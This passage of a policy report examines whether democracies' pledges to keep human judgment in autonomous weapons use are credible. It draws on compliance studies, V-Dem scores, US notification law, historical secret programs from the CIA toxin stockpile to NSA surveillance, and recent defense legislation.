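Even if Morrow's result is correct, it gives little reason to trust current pledges, because it links democracies' advantage to ratified law, and no legislature has ratified the directive, the 2023 declaration or the Lima sentence. Morrow also expected more violations where a single soldier can commit them without orders, as with the mistreatment of prisoners, than where only the high command can, as with a chemical attack. By that reasoning, an officer approving recommendations without reading them, which requires no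 order, would be a more likely violation than a general removing the officer from the process, which is a decision that leaves evidence.

Statistical studies of arms control have mostly examined whether treaties work, and only occasionally whether they work better for democracies. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), found that states that ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after adjusting for the kinds of state that ratify. Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks, in *Making It Personal* (2014), found that personal dictatorships were substantially more likely to seek nuclear weapons than other regimes. Earlier studies that compared only democracies and autocracies had found little difference. Way and Weeks's result fits the theory of elite punishment that Weeks had applied to threats, and it suggests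 that a democracy's advantage depends on the type of autocracy it is compared with.

Nuclear programs need reactors or enrichment plants, so scholars can list with some confidence the states that pursued a bomb, though their lists differ over doubtful cases. Nobody could make a similar list for weapons that choose their own targets.

### Governments choose which promises to make

A high rate of compliance might mean that treaties restrain states, or that states sign only treaties they already intend to follow. Jana von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) reexamined a finding that International Monetary Fund members that accepted a legal duty not to restrict certain payments went on to honor it. After accounting for unobserved conditions that led governments to accept the duty, she found that the legal commitment itself had little effect. Beth Simmons, who had made the original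 finding, replied with Daniel Hopkins that comparing matched, similar countries still showed that the treaty restrained its members. The dispute depended on statistical assumptions that the data alone could not settle.

The same doubt applies to comparisons between regimes. If democratic leaders avoid commitments for which voters might punish them, their record of keeping promises will look better than an autocracy's even if they are no more willing to sacrifice something to keep a promise. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made a related point in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), arguing that states often comply because the agreement requires little more than they would have done anyway.

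A promise that only stated a government's intentions could still reassure a rival at signing, but it could not hold the government to them once a war made automation attractive.

### Hidden breaches count as compliance

Researchers can record only violations that somebody discovered. Democracies probably expose more of their own misconduct, so they can look worse than autocracies that break more promises. The figures below are invented and use the same chances of exposure as the earlier worked example.

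| | Promises made | Actually broken | Chance that a breach comes to light | Breaches on record | Apparent compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 100 | 30 | 0.6 | 18 | 82% |
| Autocracies | 100 | 60 | 0.1 | 6 | 94% |

If democracies broke 30 promises and autocracies broke 60, but the chance of exposure was 60 percent for a democratic breach and 10 percent for an autocratic one, the record would show about 18 democratic breaches and 6 autocratic ones. The autocracies would appear far more honest despite breaking twice as many promises. Dividing each count by the chance of exposure would correct the record, but nobody knows those chances, because estimating them would require counting the breaches that never came to light. The bias can also favor democracies, because foreign intelligence services and inspectors look harder at some autocracies than at their own allies.

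Hidden violations distort some of the data much more than the rest. They hardly affect the data on alliances, since everyone can see whether an ally has sent its army. They matter somewhat for the laws of war, where a state can hide the torture of prisoners more easily than the bombing of a city. For pledges to keep human judgment in the use of force, they might make nearly the whole record unreliable. If a researcher in 2040 found that democracies had kept 98 percent of such pledges, the result could mean that democracies had kept their word or that most breaches had stayed secret.

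Alliance researchers can also count the occasions when a promise applied. Alliance treaties define what kind of attack obliges a state to help, so each war that meets the terms is one chance to keep or break the promise, and the rate is the number of promises kept divided by the number of chances. A human-judgment pledge applies to thousands of small decisions, on every shift and at every console, and outsiders do not know how many there were. Even a well-informed researcher who found a breach might not be able to tell whether it was one failure in ten or one in a million.

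When a government sends troops to die for an ally, future allies can cite this as evidence that it keeps its commitments. Keeping a human-judgment pledge, like keeping any assurance, produces no such event for others to cite.

### How researchers score democracy

All these comparisons depend on how researchers decide which states are democracies. The older studies mostly used Polity, a data set that rates governments from −10 to 10 according to how leaders win office, what limits they face and how freely citizens can compete for power. Researchers often call a state democratic if it scores at least 6 or 7.

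Several organizations now publish yearly ratings of how democratic countries are. Pew Research Center describes how three of them work. Freedom House relies on local experts to rate political rights and civil liberties. The Economist Intelligence Unit scores countries on elections, governance, participation, political culture and civil liberties. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks scholars to score individual features of a country's politics, such as how far the government censors the media. Five or more experts typically rate each feature, and V-Dem combines their answers into indices that run from 0 to 1.

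V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index covers free elections, the right to form parties, and freedom of expression. Its Liberal Democracy Index adds legislative and judicial checks on the executive, the rule of law, and civil liberties. These additions matter more for a promise that a government could break in secret, because they affect whether anyone would find out.

These scores depend on expert judgment, and experts can be biased in the same direction. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that more objective indicators, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, showed little worldwide decline over the previous decade, and that part of the fall in expert ratings might reflect experts growing more pessimistic. V-Dem tries to limit this problem by using several raters and publishing a range around each estimate. It also recalculates all past years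 with each release, so scores from different editions are not comparable.

### The American score

In V-Dem's latest release, which describes the situation on December 31, 2025, the United States scored 0.57 on the Liberal Democracy Index, down from 0.75 a year earlier, and ranked 51st of 179 countries. The low and high estimates for 2025 are 0.51 and 0.62, so even the high one is well below the 2024 score. The drop was about three times as large as the next largest that year and by far the largest in the United States since 1789. Only 36 of more than 25,000 yearly country observations show a larger one-year drop. The US score on the Electoral Democracy Index fell less, from 0.84 to 0.74, partly because the experts score features such as election fraud only in election years.

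V-Dem found the largest declines in the United States in oversight of the executive by bodies outside the legislature, the legislature's investigation of unlawful or unethical conduct by the executive, and freedom from media censorship. A promise of secret restraint depends most on these features. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that legislative constraints lost one third of their value in a single year and fell to their lowest point in more than a century. The report no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy, although it describes the country's elections as stable for now.

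A researcher who sorted countries by their elections alone would still count the United States as a democracy and judge its promises by the democratic average. That average comes from states whose legislatures and newspapers mostly worked, so it would overstate the credibility of a country where they had weakened. The earlier worked example shows how much this could matter. Suppose Congress had a 0.3 chance of discovering a secret breach and the press, independently, had a 0.43 chance, which together give the 0.6 assumed before. If the chance for Congress falls by a third, to 0.2, the total drops to 0.54, and a leader who would gain 10 from a breach and lose 20 if exposed still narrowly keeps her promise. If the chance for the press also falls, to 0.35, the total is 0.48 and she breaks it. Nobody knows how to convert V-Dem's scores into probabilities of exposure, but modest losses in two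 institutions can be enough to change a leader's decision when the margin was already thin.

A second reason for caution is that, in Leeds's data, states whose policymaking institutions had changed since they signed were much more likely to default. This applies even to a country that remains more democratic than its rival. The United States issued the 2023 directive, the declaration and the Lima sentence while its score was about 0.75 or higher. An analyst in Beijing reassured by American checks and balances in 2024 would have to ask which of them would still expose a breach today.

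V-Dem's 2025 scores for the United States fall in the range of its scores for the 1960s and 1970s. Nord and colleagues choose 1965 as the closest match but stress that the two situations are fundamentally different. Much of the low score then reflected the denial of civil rights to Black Americans, and Congress was a stronger check on the president than it is now. Still, a rival looking for the American record in years with similar scores would look to those decades, which include some of the country's best-documented secret programs.

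## Case histories: programs that democracies hid

The secret American programs of the 1960s and 1970s are well documented because somebody eventually exposed them. Programs that stayed hidden are missing from the record, so case histories cannot show how often democracies break their promises. But the cases show how governments kept programs from their legislatures, who revealed them, how long that took, and whether anyone faced consequences.

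### How a US program can lawfully bypass most of Congress

The Pentagon keeps its most sensitive weapons and technologies in special access programs. Even people with a top secret clearance need separate approval for each program. By law, the Defense Department must report on these programs to the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers of Congress, and it may not start a new program until 30 days after notifying them.

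The Secretary of Defense can narrow that audience by waiving part of the reporting. The U.S. Code lets him leave information out of a report if he determines, case by case, that including it would harm national security. He must still give the information, with his reasons, to the chairman and the senior minority member of each defense committee, a total of eight legislators out of 535. Patell and Guest describe a slightly wider circle that includes the leaders of the intelligence committees and each committee's staff director and security manager. A nearly identical waiver exists for a second class of restricted Pentagon programs, run under what the department calls alternative compensatory control measures.

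Covert actions, which are operations to influence conditions abroad in which the government intends to hide the American role, have their own notification procedure. The president normally has to notify Congress's two intelligence committees beforehand. According to *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (Erwin, 2013), a 1980 law lets him limit advance notice to eight members of Congress when he determines that extraordinary circumstances affecting vital US interests make this essential. This "Gang of Eight" is made up of the party leaders in each chamber and the chairman and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. Congress tightened some reporting rules in 2010 but, according to the Congressional Research Service, left this structure alone.

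Patell and Guest identify two further gaps. The president can skip advance notice if he informs the committees "in a timely fashion", and Congress and the executive branch have disagreed about what that means. He can also keep the full committees uninformed after 180 days by telling the eight that the extraordinary circumstances continue.

Members who receive a limited briefing can do little with it. The Congressional Research Service (2019) says that these briefings leave no written record and that members may not take notes. Representative Jane Harman, who had received them, complained in 2006 that the eight could not consult their lawyers or talk to committee colleagues. Legislators have mostly obeyed this ban, although the Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* observes that it seems to rest more on convention than on any binding rule.

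A secretly automated weapon would probably not count as covert action, since the legal definition excludes traditional military activities. It would more likely belong to a waived special access program. It might also belong to an ordinary classified unit, where changing a weapon's settings does not start a new program and so triggers none of these notices.

### A presidential promise that two officers ignored

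On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, and in February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. He ordered the military to destroy its stocks, though no treaty yet required any of this. The renunciation is one of the closest precedents for today's human-judgment pledges because it was also a publicly announced executive policy.

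Since 1952 the CIA had relied on a special division of the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, to develop and store poisons for clandestine use. Colby (1975) told the Senate in *Statement by W. E. Colby Director of Central Intelligence* that only two or three agency officers at a time had access to this work and that they wrote little down. In 1970 the Army destroyed the stockpile it held for the CIA, except for about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, which the branch chief in charge had moved to an agency laboratory after talking to his project officer. He later explained that destroying the toxin made no sense to him because isolating it had been so difficult and expensive. Both men agreed that they had told no one, including their immediate superior.

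Richard Helms, then director of the CIA, recalled giving clear instructions to destroy everything. If a Soviet diplomat had asked him in 1972 whether the agency had destroyed its poisons, he would probably have said yes and believed it. Audience costs could not have prevented the agency from keeping them, because audience costs deter leaders and the leaders did not know. A human-judgment pledge has the same weakness, since a defense minister may make it sincerely while a few officers who find the rule wasteful ignore it.

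The agency missed the Fort Detrick project in mid-1973, when it tried to identify all its questionable activities. The project came up only in late April 1975, when an officer who was not directly involved mentioned it after Colby had repeatedly told employees to report such activities. On May 20, searchers found the toxin and 8 milligrams of cobra venom in a little-used vault of about 8 by 10 feet.

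The agency told the White House and the chairmen of its four oversight committees at once, and in mid-June it told the Senate committee that was investigating the intelligence services. The committee, named after its chairman, Frank Church, opened its public hearings with the case on September 16. In the transcript, which is in the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976), Church describes five years of disobedience both to a president and to a solemn international commitment. The claim about the international commitment needs qualifying, because the Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for less than eight weeks when searchers opened the vault. Governments signed it in April 1972, and it took effect on March 26, 1975, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a history of these agreements.

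The investigations of 1975 led Congress to create permanent intelligence committees and, in 1978, to pass the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which generally requires a secret court's approval for spying on communications inside the United States. The toxin played a small part in prompting these reforms. The legal limits they set were later at issue in another secret program.

### Programs that tested the wording of a pledge

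The same renunciation came into question again when *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) revealed in The New York Times that the government had been secretly copying the steps a hostile state might take to build germ weapons. The 1972 treaty forbids developing such weapons but allows protective work, and it does not define the boundary between the two.

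The CIA's project, Clear Vision, began in 1997. Agency officials feared that someone was selling a small Soviet-designed germ bomb on the international market. When their spies failed to obtain one, they had a model built without a fuse and used harmless substitutes to test how well it would spread germs. Pentagon experts meanwhile built a germ factory in the Nevada desert from commercially available parts to show how easily a terrorist could do the same. They made only harmless material there. In 2001 the Pentagon was also planning to produce a more potent strain of anthrax, which Russian scientists had already created, to test the American vaccine against it.

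Agency and White House lawyers judged the model bomb lawful because its purpose was defensive. After the tests ended in 2000, officials argued again about whether it was lawful and did not agree. A State Department official held that the treaty barred even a partial model, whatever the reason for building it. A CIA spokesman said the agency had briefed the staff of the National Security Council and the relevant congressional committees. But former officials told the reporters that the White House never knew the full scope of the work, that the Pentagon had not told the White House about its factory, and that nobody briefed President Bill Clinton.

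The disclosure had few consequences for the government. The White House acknowledged the research on the day the article appeared and called it defensive, RFE/RL (2001) reported. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, formerly the top lawyer at the US arms control agency, called the government's reading of the treaty a gross misrepresentation. James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated it, thought the work "foolish, but not illegal". Brugger reported in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* that European governments said nothing publicly, although one European official worried that other states would now find it easier to pass off suspicious work as defense. Leonard told Brugger that marginal, arguable violations rarely become big issues unless some government takes them up for reasons of its own. The attacks of September 11 came a week after the disclosure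 and drew attention away from it.

News of a broken human-judgment pledge could meet a similar reception, with a few former officials objecting and allies keeping quiet.

The germ projects may also have contributed to the Bush administration's decision, weeks before the article appeared, to reject a draft agreement that would have opened some defensive laboratories to foreign inspectors. Officials told Miller and colleagues that protecting secret projects was a significant reason for the rejection, but a Pentagon spokeswoman quoted by Brugger denied any connection. If the officials were right, a government with a doubtful program has an extra reason to refuse inspections that might reassure its rivals.

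Whether Britain's Chevaline program broke a promise also depended on wording. In the early 1970s, planners worried that Soviet defenses around Moscow could stop the submarine-launched Polaris missiles that carried Britain's nuclear deterrent. Chevaline was a redesigned front end for the missile, with decoys to confuse those defenses. In October 1974 the Labour Party campaigned on a manifesto that renounced any intention of moving to a new generation of strategic nuclear weapons. In office, Harold Wilson and then James Callaghan continued Chevaline with a small group of senior ministers, while Parliament voted the money without knowing what it was for. They could argue that an improved Polaris was not a new generation, and the manifesto did not define the term.

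The next government's defense secretary, the Conservative Francis Pym, announced Chevaline to the House of Commons in January 1980 and put its cost at about £1 billion. An early estimate had been £175 million, though inflation explains part of the increase. In 1982, the Commons committee that audits public spending criticized the Ministry of Defence for not keeping Parliament informed. The Royal Navy put Chevaline into service the same year.

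### Surveillance that officials hid from courts and legislators

After September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to collect some calls and messages entering or leaving the United States without the court orders required by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). He renewed the order roughly every 45 days. The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the inspectors general of five agencies, shows that few people knew enough about the program to object.

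The White House controlled who knew about the program. For the first year and a half, one Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, wrote the legal opinions that supported it, and his superior, whose office issued them, did not know the program existed. Until January 2006 the only members of the surveillance court who knew were its presiding judges, first Royce Lamberth and then Colleen Kollar-Kotelly. In October 2001 the White House briefed four members of Congress, the chairman and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. Dennis Blair, a later director of national intelligence, told the Senate that the program was not covert action, and so should not have come under the limited-notice rules, as the Federation of American Scientists noted.

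NSA officials gave 17 briefings to members of Congress or their staff before the public learned of the program. Michael Hayden, the agency's director when the program began, told the inspectors that nobody at any briefing had suggested stopping it, which the conditions of the briefings help explain. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that, without staff or lawyers to advise him, he could neither fully evaluate the program nor endorse it. He kept a copy in a sealed envelope, and the public saw the letter only after newspapers had revealed the program.

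The strongest resistance came from inside the executive branch. Two new lawyers who gained access to the program in 2003 concluded that Yoo's opinions misdescribed some of its activities and left out a relevant part of the law. In March 2004 the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to certify the program. The White House renewed it without the Justice Department's agreement, then agreed to changes after several senior officials came close to resigning. This internal check worked, but outsiders did not know about it at the time, so it could not have reassured foreign governments or anyone else that the United States was complying with the law.

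Officials also prepared for an eventual investigation. Alberto Gonzales, then White House counsel, told the inspectors that the attorney general's certification would have political value if Congress or an inspector general later reviewed the program. The prospect of such a review made him want a signature, but the surveillance continued.

*Bush Lets U.S. Spy on Callers Without Courts* (Risen and Lichtblau, 2005) exposed the program in The New York Times on December 16, 2005, a little over four years after it began. Nearly a dozen current and former officials had talked to the reporters because they were worried about the program's legality and oversight. The White House had asked the newspaper not to publish the article, and the newspaper held it for a year while doing more reporting. In January 2007 the government moved the surveillance under court orders, and in 2008 Congress passed a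 law that authorized much of what the president had begun on his own. The inspectors' classified report stayed secret longer, until the Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG) released a partly declassified version after The New York Times sued.

The bulk collection of Americans' phone records lasted longer, even though more people knew about it. From 2006 the surveillance court secretly accepted the government's argument that a law on business records allowed the NSA to gather records of nearly everyone's calls. Members of the intelligence committees knew about the program. One of them, Senator Ron Wyden, warned in 2011 that Americans would be angry when they found out how the government was interpreting the law, but he could not reveal the interpretation. In March 2013 he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, in an open hearing whether the NSA collected any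 type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered that it did not, at least not wittingly, and Wyden, who knew that it did, could not publicly contradict him.

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave classified documents to journalists, who began publishing them in June 2013 and exposed the program. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency, concluded that the law did not authorize the program, and in May 2015 a federal appeals court agreed. The USA FREEDOM Act, signed on June 2, 2015, ended the program, according to PCLOB. Of these histories, this is the clearest case of exposure leading to the end of a secret program. It also shows that judges and legislators may know of a program for years before the public benefits from their knowledge.

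### Nuclear secrets in Israel, Japan and South Korea

In December 1960, after American officials had discovered a reactor near Dimona in the Negev desert, Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told Israel's parliament that it was for peaceful purposes only. American scientists who visited during the 1960s did not find the underground plant where Israel separated plutonium. Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so the promise at stake was Ben-Gurion's own. But in 1970 The New York Times reported that the US government assumed Israel had a bomb or the parts for one.

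Detailed evidence came from Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona who had secretly photographed it. London's Sunday Times published his account on October 5, 1986, nearly 26 years after Ben-Gurion's statement. By then Israeli agents had lured him to Rome and abducted him. A closed court sentenced him to 18 years in prison, and he spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. His punishment for revealing the breach gave other insiders a reason to stay silent. Israel still does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons.

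Japan's government concealed nuclear arrangements with the United States. From 1960 the United States had to consult Tokyo before bringing nuclear weapons into Japan, and in 1967 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato declared that Japan would not possess, produce or admit them. Ministers assured parliament that no such weapons had entered, reasoning that Washington had never asked for consultation. But the two governments had a tacit understanding that warships carrying nuclear weapons could call at Japanese ports without consultation. In 1969 Sato also signed a secret minute with Nixon that would let the United States bring nuclear weapons back to Okinawa in an emergency.

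A retired American admiral, Gene La Rocque, told Congress in 1974 that US ships did not unload their nuclear weapons before entering Japanese ports. Edwin Reischauer, a former ambassador to Tokyo, said much the same in 1981. Japanese governments were able to keep denying it for another generation because one party held power almost without a break. When the opposition won the 2009 election, its foreign minister ordered an inquiry, and in March 2010 a panel of scholars confirmed the understanding on port calls, 50 years after it began. By then voters had little left to punish, because most of the ministers responsible were dead and the United States had taken nuclear weapons off its surface ships in the early 1990s.

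South Korea's case was much smaller. In early 2000 scientists at a state research institute used lasers to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium, part of it to 77 percent, close to weapons grade. The country had promised to declare such work to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, and had agreed with North Korea in 1992 not to have enrichment facilities. The government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge. It disclosed the experiments in August 2004, after a new agreement with the IAEA required fuller declarations and gave inspectors wider access. The agency's board expressed serious concern but did not refer the matter to the Security Council.

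This is the only one of these disclosures that an inspection agreement prompted. No agreement of that kind exists for military software.

### The cases side by side

| Program | Promise or law at stake | Who knew | How it came out | Years hidden | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA toxins | Nixon's renunciation, 1969–70 | Two CIA officers | A colleague reported the project, 1975 | 5 | Hearings; part of wider reform |
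| US biodefense projects | 1972 germ-weapons treaty | CIA, Pentagon, some White House staff; Congress, by the CIA's account | Officials talked to reporters, 2001 | 4 | Muted reaction, no penalty |
| NSA warrantless surveillance | FISA | Selected officials, a few legislators, one judge at a time | Officials talked to reporters, 2005 | 4 | Court orders in 2007, a law authorizing much of it in 2008 |
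| Bulk phone records | Law on business records | Surveillance court, intelligence committees | Snowden, 2013 | 7 | Congress ended it, 2015 |
| Chevaline | Labour's 1974 manifesto | A few ministers, officials and contractors | A new government announced it, 1980 | 5 | Criticism; in service in 1982 |
| Israel's bomb | Ben-Gurion's 1960 statement | A few leaders, plant staff; US suspicions | Vanunu, 1986 | 26 | Prison for Vanunu; program continued |
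| Japan's port-call understanding | Assurances that nuclear weapons did not enter | Some leaders and diplomats; Washington | Retired US admiral, 1974; official inquiry, 2010 | 14, or 50 to official confirmation | No one punished |
| South Korean enrichment | Duties to the IAEA; 1992 accord with the North | Scientists, by the government's account | Declared under stricter inspection rules, 2004 | 4 | Rebuke without referral |

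Only the disclosure about phone records led a government to end a program outright, except in the toxin case, where the president's orders had already required destruction. No head of government lost office over any of the eight cases. The worked example in the theory section set the punishment for exposure at twice the gain from cheating, which seems too high given these cases.

Parliaments and congressional committees seldom made the first disclosure, although they mattered a great deal afterwards. Insiders revealed most of the American programs. In Britain and Japan, full confirmation came when a rival party took office and gained access to the files. An analyst in another country should therefore pay particular attention to changes of government. A year without disclosures after the opposition has taken office and read its predecessor's papers is stronger evidence that no program is hidden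 than five such years under one party. A new government may still keep the secret, as Labour did after inheriting Chevaline from the Conservatives.

### How secrets left autocracies

*Nuclear blindness*, an overview of the Soviet and Iraqi germ-weapons programs, describes how the Soviet Union hid a vast program behind the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, and how foreign governments learned its scale largely from defectors, including Kanadjan Alibekov, a senior manager who left in 1992. Iraq started its own program in the 1980s. In July 1995, under pressure from UN inspectors it had to accept after losing the 1991 Gulf War, it confessed to making germ agents. It revealed much more after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, fled to Jordan that August. In 2002, an exile opposition group made public the existence of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz.

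People in these countries could not take a secret to a newspaper or wait for an opposition party to open the files. They had to leave or pass the information to someone abroad, and few could do either. The disclosures also tended to reach foreign intelligence services first, which might keep them secret. That secrecy does not disadvantage a rival defense ministry, which needs the information but does not need the public to have it. Democracies' advantage in openness is therefore probably larger for citizens than for hostile governments with good spies. Vanunu belongs partly with the defectors, because he was abroad when he gave his story to a foreign newspaper.

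### What silence proves

A rival can also learn something when no scandal appears. Suppose an analyst estimates a 20 percent chance that another government is secretly breaking its pledge, and a breach has a 10 percent chance of being exposed each year. Out of 100 such governments, 20 would be cheating, and after five years about 8 of those would have been exposed and 12 would not. The 80 honest governments would also have clean records, so about 12 of the 92 governments with no scandal would be cheating. Five years without a scandal therefore lowers the analyst's estimate from 20 percent to about 13 percent.

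If *p* is the initial estimate of the probability of a hidden breach and *r* is the chance that such a breach would be exposed in a given year, the estimate after *n* years without exposure is *p*(1 − *r*)ⁿ divided by *p*(1 − *r*)ⁿ + (1 − *p*). This assumes there are no false reports of a breach.

| Yearly chance of exposure | Cheats still hidden after 5 years, of 20 | Estimate after 5 quiet years | Estimate after 15 quiet years |
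|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | 18% | 16% |
| 10% | 12 | 13% | 5% |
| 30% | 3 | 4% | 0.1% |

If a hidden program has a 30 percent chance of being exposed each year, five years without exposure are strong reassurance that no such program exists. At 2 percent a year, five years provide almost no reassurance, and even fifteen provide little.

The eight cases give a rough idea of which annual exposure rate to use. The programs stayed hidden for 69 years in total, counting Japan's until the admiral spoke in 1974. Eight exposures in 69 years is about 12 percent a year. Counting Japan's until the official confirmation in 2010 raises the total to 105 years and lowers the rate to about 8 percent.

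Both figures are too high because they leave out programs that nobody exposed, which would add years to the total without adding an exposure. If there were one unexposed 20-year program for each program in the table, the total would rise from 69 years to 229 and the rate would fall to 3.5 percent. With three for each, the rate would be about 1.5 percent. Nobody knows how many programs stayed hidden. The table also covers famous cases, not a random sample, and the count depends on judgments such as when to date Israel's exposure.

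Still, an annual exposure rate of 30 percent looks implausible. At that rate, only about one breach in 150 would stay hidden for 14 years, and two of the eight lasted at least that long. The cases support a rate of at most about 10 percent, and it could be 2 percent once we allow for programs that were never exposed. If an analyst began with a 20 percent estimate that a state was in breach, five years without an exposure should probably lower that estimate to between 13 and 18 percent.

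The chance of exposure also varies from year to year. It may be close to zero in ordinary years, but it rises sharply in a few. The toxin came to light during a major inquiry into American intelligence, and South Korea's experiments came to light when new inspection rules took effect. A lack of revelations during a war inquiry or a change of government should therefore count for more than the table implies, and a lack of revelations in other years for less.

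### Whether secret AI programs would leak more slowly

Fewer insiders should mean fewer leaks. If each person who knew about a breach had a 0.1 percent chance of disclosing it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one disclosure would be about 9.5 percent a year with 100 insiders and about 2 percent with 20. The 0.1 percent figure is invented for illustration.

Very few people may need to know about a secret decision to let an air-defense battery choose its own targets. The engineers who built the autonomous mode need not know about the breach, because building the mode may be lawful. If a commander uses it without the required approval, perhaps only the commander, the crew and a few staff officers will know. The CIA's toxin sat in a vault where searchers could find it, but a unit can restore a weapon's settings in minutes.

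The cases do not fit a simple rule that secrets come out sooner when more people know them, though. Two officers kept the toxin, and this came out in five years. Chevaline involved weapons laboratories, contractors and the Navy, and it also took about five years to reach Parliament. Dimona had a large staff, yet one technician provided the detailed account after a quarter of a century. Insiders' beliefs and fears seem to have mattered at least as much as their number. Nearly a dozen officials talked about warrantless surveillance because they thought it might be illegal. Israelis who worked at Dimona may have thought the bomb kept their country alive, and after 1986 they could see what happened to a colleague who talked.

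By that measure, the American human-judgment standard is unlikely to lead many people to leak. An operator who believes a weapon protects his unit, and whose rules require "appropriate" judgment, may not think he has seen a breach.

Some features of AI make secrecy harder. A military that used an autonomous mode widely would have to train many crews in it. Contractors maintain the software and keep their own records, and some of their employees object to military work. If a weapon killed the wrong people, investigators would ask what had selected the target. But these features are most likely to expose a breach that is large or goes wrong. A small breach that works as intended could stay hidden for a long time, so a 2 to 4 percent yearly chance of exposure seems a better guess than 10 percent.

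The difference matters for the leader in the earlier worked example, who gained 10 by cheating and lost 20 if caught. Suppose she expects to serve eight years. If the annual chance of exposure is 10 percent, the chance of exposure before she leaves is 57 percent. Her expected punishment is then 11.4, slightly more than she gains by cheating, so she keeps her word. If the annual chance is 3 percent, the chance over eight years is only 22 percent and the expected punishment is 4.3, so she cheats. At that rate, the chance of exposure would take about 30 years to reach the 0.6 that the example assumed for a democracy.

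## The American human-judgment rule in Congress

In the past, Congress was seldom the first to disclose a secret program, and it passed most of its reforms after a scandal. It has acted earlier on military AI. Since 2023 it has used the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy, to make the Pentagon report on how it applies Directive 3000.09. But Congress has not put the directive's central promise of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, so the Pentagon can still change or drop it without a vote.

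### Duties to report

Under the act for fiscal year 2024, whenever the department changes the directive, the defense secretary must describe and explain the change to the defense committees of both chambers within 30 days. The act for 2025 added a yearly report on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department has approved and deployed, including any for which it waived the senior review.

The 2025 act also includes a statement of policy that the Pentagon's use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima sentence covers the decision and this statement covers its execution, but neither covers the warning that might prompt that decision. The statement also provides no penalty and no procedure for checking whether the department follows it.

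In the act for 2026, Congress required faster notice of waivers, which the department already had to list in the yearly report. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text. The secretary must notify the defense committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver under the directive "or any successor directive", so renaming the rule would not end the duty. The notice must explain the waiver, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. Congress made the duty part of permanent military law, so it doesn't lapse with the yearly act.

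Suppose the deputy secretary waives the review on March 1 so that commanders can use a new drone swarm in a war that begins that week. The committees might first learn of the waiver on March 31. They could then hold a hearing or try to cut off the money, but by then the swarm could already have been choosing its own targets for most of a month.

The duty to notify the committees also depends on officials recording a waiver. If a crew switches a weapon into an autonomous mode without asking anybody, there is no waiver and the committees are not notified. The Pentagon could also reduce the number of waivers by exempting more weapons from review, as it did in 2023 for systems that defend drones and uncrewed vessels. The committees would learn of the exemption under the 2024 act, but they would no longer be notified about each weapon.

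The waiver notice must be unclassified, although the secretary may add a classified annex. The law does not require anyone to publish the notice, but a committee could release it or announce each year how many it had received. Announcing that it had received none would give a rival some evidence that the secretary had issued no waivers, because issuing one without notifying the committee would break the law.

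The same section expanded the yearly report on autonomous weapons to cover legal reviews. The 2023 directive no longer expressly bars officials from waiving these reviews, but the committees can now check whether they were done, at least for the weapons in the report.

### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gives the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and requires yearly reviews to keep up with new AI capabilities. The update must respect the chain of command and fit the administration's AI policy, which calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and holds commanders responsible for keeping the use of AI lawful.

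The memorandum never mentions human judgment, and it refers to human oversight only to complain that America's competitors use military AI with little regard for it. It does require systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A weapon that chose its own targets would probably meet that definition if an officer watched it and could switch it off. If the Pentagon replaced "human judgment" with "controllability", it could follow the president's order and still weaken the pledge.

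The yearly review adds another uncertainty. The 2012 text lasted a little over ten years. If each yearly review had, as a made-up example, a 5 percent chance of weakening the central sentence, that sentence would have about a 60 percent chance of surviving ten reviews.

The revision could also strengthen the rule. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. That would close much of the directive's largest gap, because a targeting program would need approval even if a person fired the missile. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also favors updating the definitions, arguing that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

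Other parts of NSPM-11 reduce what outsiders can learn. It provides for a classified annex, so a rival could read the new directive without knowing whether secret guidance qualified it. It also rescinds the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum, ending the yearly inventories that Patel had hoped agencies would summarize for the public. NSPM-11 orders a new governance policy with reporting requirements but contains no commitment to publish any reports.

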